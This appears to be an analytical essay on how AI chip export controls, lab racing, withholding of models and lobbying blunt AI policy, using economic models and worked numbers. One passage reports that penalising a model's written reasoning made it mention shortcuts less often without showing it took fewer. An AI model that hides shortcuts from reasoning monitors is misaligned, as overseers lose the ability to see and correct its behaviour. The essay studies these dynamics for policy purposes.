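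US officials and their critics have used both standards. Huang wants the US to protect national security and also to "maximize our exports", and market share is the right measure of the second aim. McGuire describes the goal as the largest possible American lead in AI, so he compares the total computing power of the chips each side produces. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest estimate of its plans he had found, and four million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Nvidia's best chips, which were five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025, would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. But industry analysts cited by ABC News say Huawei's newest chips are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures.

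McGuire's comparison is good evidence of an American lead, but weaker evidence that the controls caused it. Nvidia sells worldwide and has its chips made in TSMC's best factories, so Huawei would probably trail far behind anyway. The controls account only for the part of the gap that would disappear without them.

The reaction to the rental rule is more telling, because losing access to foreign data centres would be only an inconvenience if Huawei could already replace Nvidia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Kok and colleagues, who report both warnings, add that bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, TikTok's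 owner. Foreign data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power, according to Hutong, and domestic factories have little room to make up the loss. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had expected the rented total to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

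### How much of the effect survives

Estimates of China's total computing power vary with what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips and estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or about 14% of its estimated world total of 20 million. An official who looked only at ownership would miss more than half of the computing power Chinese developers can use.

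Judging whether the controls were defeated depends heavily on how much computing power China would have had without them. McGuire says that China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Suppose that without them it would now have 20% of the world's AI computing power, or 4 million of 20 million units. It has 2.8 million, so on this rough estimate the controls have cut its computing power by 30%. If its companies own only about one million units (5% of the world total), the controls would have cost China 3 million without smuggling and rental, which have replaced 1.8 million, or 60%, of that loss.

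However, the inputs are weak, because Nvidia's revenue from China included chips for video games and McGuire is confident only that the Chinese share of its AI computing power was above 9%. If the share was 9%, China would have had 1.8 million units without the controls, fewer than it probably has now. If it was 25%, and current supply matches ChinaTalk's lowest figure, China has 3.2 million fewer units than it would have had. These totals alone can't rule out that the responses completely cancelled the effect of the controls. The year-long waits and the willingness to pay smugglers suggest that they did not, though AI chips are scarce everywhere and Nvidia can barely meet US demand.

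### Would Huawei have grown anyway?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Huawei announced its first Ascend 910 in 2018. ABC News dates the rush for self-sufficiency from 2019, when the US cut Huawei off from some advanced technology. A trend that predates the 2022 controls may therefore be partly a response to an earlier US restriction, so whether an intervention was defeated depends on which one is being judged.

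Suppose that in the invented example, domestic output would have grown from 5 units to 20 without the ban, while imports stayed at 100. Total supply would then have been 120 units instead of 40, so the ban reduced it by 80, not by the 65 found by comparing supply with the starting year. The ban caused only 10 of the 25 units of growth in domestic output. The more of Huawei's growth that would have happened without the controls, the weaker the claim that they created a rival, and the more computing power they have denied to China.

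The 2022 rules also had opposing effects on Chinese chipmaking. The ban on Nvidia's chips sent customers to Huawei, while the ban on advanced machines made it harder for Huawei to supply them. Even Tao's generally upbeat article about Chinese chips identifies the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a remaining bottleneck. Anyone who says that the controls as a whole sped up Chinese chipmaking has to show that the added demand outweighed the limits on machines.

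Researchers could compare Huawei's output with forecasts and factory plans from before October 2022. If output is well above what those implied, and investment jumped soon after the controls, that would suggest the controls sped up Huawei's growth. Output in line with existing plans would suggest a trend that was already under way. Researchers could also look at Chinese industries that make chips the US never restricted. A similar rise in the domestic share there would suggest that Beijing's industrial policy was responsible, though that policy might also be a reaction to fear of future controls. And they could compare Chinese companies that depended heavily on Nvidia in 2022 with those that didn't, much as Juhász compared French regions that lost different amounts of British trade. If the controls caused the switch, the dependent companies should have put more money and engineering time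 into Huawei's chips once the rules took effect.

The H200 episode comes closest to a test so far. When Washington again allowed China to buy a good Nvidia chip, several large Chinese internet companies bought about 10,000 each, and Beijing held back further purchases. Huawei's current market share therefore depends on protection from Beijing as well as on American controls.

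## How AI regulation and safety measures can cause racing, displacement and political reaction

The US government aimed its chip controls at a foreign rival, but a country's rules for its own AI developers and companies' voluntary safeguards also provoke responses. A developer may fear that careful work will let a competitor get ahead, users may switch to a model with fewer restrictions, and an industry that dislikes a law can campaign against it.

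### Racing

Safety work takes time and computing power. If one developer does it and its rivals don't, the rivals are more likely to reach the next advance first, so the careful developer comes under pressure to cut back. When it does, the others have less reason to be careful, which creates a reinforcing loop.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a certain number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms building it, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops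 out still suffers any catastrophe another firm causes, so it may as well try to win.

A government that limits firms' resources, for example by capping computing power, always delays AGI. The limit also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives if the number of firms is below this same cutoff, and less dangerous if the number is above it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each of n firms puts a share f of its resources into speed, and AGI built in this way ends in catastrophe with probability f. The winner gains 1 if its AGI is safe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. A firm that put everything into speed would need 1/R years on average, where R measures its resources, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. When no firm can gain by changing its share,

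(3n − 1)f² − (n − 1 − 4d)f − d = 0

where d = 0.1/R. The table compares R = 1 with a cut of 90%.

| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe, full resources | Risk after the cut | Average wait for AGI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 24% | 2.3 and 21 years |
| 3 (the cutoff) | 25% | 25% | 1.3 and 13 years |
| 6 | 29% | 27% | 0.6 and 6 years |

After the cut in resources, shifting effort from speed to safety delays AGI for longer. With two firms, AGI is beneficial on average, so the firms want to avoid the delay and do less safety work. With six firms, AGI is harmful on average, so they welcome the delay and do more safety work, but they still don't drop out. With full resources, each of the six expects to lose 0.16 by racing and 0.27 by dropping out.

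Even with two firms, a government might accept three more points of risk in return for almost 19 more years to prepare, a benefit this simple version leaves out. Nobody has measured where the real cutoff lies, but the result is a reason not to assume that a cap on computing power must make AI safer.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a developer can credibly commit to slowing down, its rivals slow down too, although opponents of safeguards often say they would speed up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result for three labs that each put half their computing power into research and together run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. By Gan's formula, it would fall only to 61% if they kept up their pace.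 Rivals can also speed up in this model when the restraint is small and the prize for leading is small compared with the rest of what a lab stands to lose.

When one lab holds back, two others are still racing. A common rule at the same research share would lower the risk to 6%, and one lab acting alone achieves only 27% of that reduction. The shortfall here comes more from the restraint not covering the other two labs than from any reaction by them.

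Gan does find that labs would respond to better safety research by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If each month of safety research taught labs 25% more, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace. But the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. At the higher levels of productivity that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk, so most of the benefit remains. In the terms used for the chip ban, g is between about 0.35 and 0.5. These figures are illustrations, because Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario and assumed the 50% research share.

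*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would hit every competitor whoever caused it, so the risk cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, however large the catastrophe. The labs in Gan's model, by contrast, count part of the danger they add. If *Strategic Preemption* is right, convincing AI companies that the danger is greater would not slow them down.

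#### What company policies say about rivals

Companies have begun to account for this problem in their safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

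Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the stricter recommendations alone, but it promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs.

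The stricter safeguards can lapse when a careless rival catches up. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but has not promised one. The second promise also depends on every competitor being careful, so one careless competitor is enough to void it.

OpenAI allowed for a reduction more directly in April 2025, when its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions should limit how far one company's carelessness spreads, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The clause may change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite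 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that a framework for this was still being prepared.

#### Binding rivals together

To weaken the racing loop, all the serious rivals need to make a commitment that each can verify. Gan's common rule lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. But each lab would gain by secretly speeding up, so inspectors would need to see how much computing power goes into research. Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

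Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but it is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. In Gan's model, if the audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would put all the rest into research and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on research would lower the risk to 4%.

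### Displacement

When a developer withholds a dangerous model, people who wanted to misuse it look for a substitute, and each one they find reduces the effect of withholding. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for open-weight releases, which anyone can download and modify. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal the model, train a copy on its answers or wait for a comparable foreign release. If they find a substitute at a constant rate λ, the chance that they still have none after t years is

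e^(−λt)

When an AI model is withheld, the share of users still without a substitute shrinks along the same curve as the shortfall did when the chip ban's target built its own factories. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, which would leave 39% of them without a substitute after one year and 6% after three. The rate for defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, is 0.70, which would leave half of them without one after one year and 12% after three. Withholding the model would therefore delay defenders longer than attackers, but it works well against casual misusers, who have few other ways to get such a model.

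Commey also works out how fast substitution has to be before release becomes the better policy. In the simplest version, where harm is proportional to capability, let θ be the advantage of control if attackers could never find a substitute, as a fraction of all the harm they could do with the model. The threshold is

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

where ρ is the discount rate. With Commey's ρ of 0.35 and a θ of one half, λ* is 0.35 a year. Release is then better if attackers would need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If casual misuse would be bad enough, θ is above 1 and control is better however fast the attackers are.

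A developer can also give defenders the model first and release it later. This helps only if the defenders deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute. With Commey's baseline figures, a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers, it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited window would hardly improve on that.

These results do not settle whether developers should release their models. Permanent control was best in 18% of the 2,048 combinations of inputs Commey tried. That share fell to 8% with a narrower range of inputs and rose to 32% with a wider one. Commey's model is more useful for showing what a developer should find out first, above all how long each group would need to find a substitute.

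Displacement can make a rule harmful overall, because activity may move somewhere more dangerous. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and cut off an account, but it can do neither once the user moves to a downloaded model. Paz's checklist includes a similar move by firms, towards practices that are harder to see. Suppose a rule halves the harm done by each user who stays, but a fifth of users leave for services where each does three times the original harm. Total harm is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, the same as before the rule, and if any more users leave, the rule does net harm. The argument depends on estimates of how many people move and how much worse the alternative is, and those who make it rarely give either.

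Something similar can happen in training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often. That drop did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

Wider coverage weakens displacement because substitution rates add up across routes. Suppose attackers' rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.25 from theft, 0.40 from copying the model's answers and 0.30 from foreign releases. Stopping theft alone would lengthen their average wait from about 13 months to 17, and stopping the copying as well would lengthen it to 40. The US rule on rented chips similarly extends the chip controls to a route they had left open.

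The alternative is to control something that has few substitutes. Chinese companies found it easier to get AI chips in other ways than to replace the most advanced lithography machines. By the same reasoning, regulating the few companies that train the largest models may work better than regulating the thousands that use them, at least until smaller developers can match those models.

### Political reaction

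*Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) explains weak regulation with a diagram of three feedback loops. Two are reinforcing loops driven by insecurity between states. In the "Build Race", governments that feel threatened support their AI industries, which become more capable and make other governments feel threatened. In the "Sinking Floor", the same governments refuse binding international commitments, so the agreements they reach are too weak to reassure anyone and the insecurity continues.

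The third loop, the "Lagging Brake", is a balancing loop in which AI does visible harm, the public demands oversight and governments regulate. It works slowly because harms take time to surface. Lobbying, which grows with investment in AI, also weakens it. Meanwhile, capable models spread to thousands of companies, which makes it harder to decide whom to regulate. The model from AI Safety Camp has a similar loop, with industry money working against it.

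Reddy cites the international AI summits as evidence for the Sinking Floor, because their declarations became broader while their commitments became weaker. At the 2025 Paris summit, the US and Britain refused to sign the declaration and China signed it, so Reddy is wrong to write that the two most capable states walked away. The diagram also has no numbers, so it cannot show whether the brake is only late or too weak to work.

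US state laws have provoked the kind of lobbying that Reddy describes. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety bill. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may favour industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

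Opponents of the state laws also tried to override them at the federal level. Their proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws met political resistance of its own, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The effort continued in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027. Companies had lobbied for more time, but the technical standards they needed to comply with the rules were also late, so some delay was likely even without the lobbying. It is similarly unclear how much of the AI industry's political spending in the United States is a response to state AI laws, because a fast-growing industry would probably spend more on politics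 anyway. The cases show that the feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is. To estimate its strength, researchers could compare political spending in states that proposed strict AI laws with spending in similar states that did not, before and after the bills appeared.

Reddy proposes speeding up the regulatory response. A dramatic event can do this, as when governments began to consider oversight before release after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Governments can also improve their monitoring to notice problems earlier. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Such reports shorten only the time it takes to notice a problem. The state still needs people who can interpret them and an agency with the power to act, or the industry will have years to organise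 against the next law.

### Does this reasoning excuse inaction?

Anyone who wants to block a rule can find a feedback loop that might defeat it. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman identified three arguments that opponents of reform had used since the French Revolution. They claimed that a reform would change nothing (futility), worsen the problem it was meant to solve (perversity), or endanger something valuable that society already had (jeopardy). In debates about AI, people similarly say that dangerous models will spread anyway, that restraint by careful labs lets careless ones take the lead, and that safety rules will make America lose its advantage over China. Hirschman did not think such arguments were always wrong, but he noticed that futility and perversity are hard to reconcile, since futility implies that society barely responds to reform and perversity implies that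 it reacts strongly.

Deregulation can also defeat its own purpose. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that when one country drops safeguards to get ahead, its rivals do the same, so the lead soon disappears while the added danger remains for everyone. He notes that the gap in test performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The gap in computing power is much wider, so a lead may last longer than he suggests. But the feedback loop he describes is at least as plausible as the ones people cite against regulation.

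Both sides should specify the feedback loop, its strength and its delay. Someone who calls a rule futile should say who will respond and how strongly. Cancelling 90% of a rule's effect requires a loop strength (g) of 9, far more than the response to better safety research in Gan's model. Someone who calls the rule perverse also has to identify an overshoot, capacity that outlasts the rule, or a shift of activity to somewhere more dangerous. A jeopardy argument concerns a variable other than the one the rule targets, so it needs its own estimate of what society would lose. If the response will take five years, the rule may still be worth having for what people can do in the meantime.
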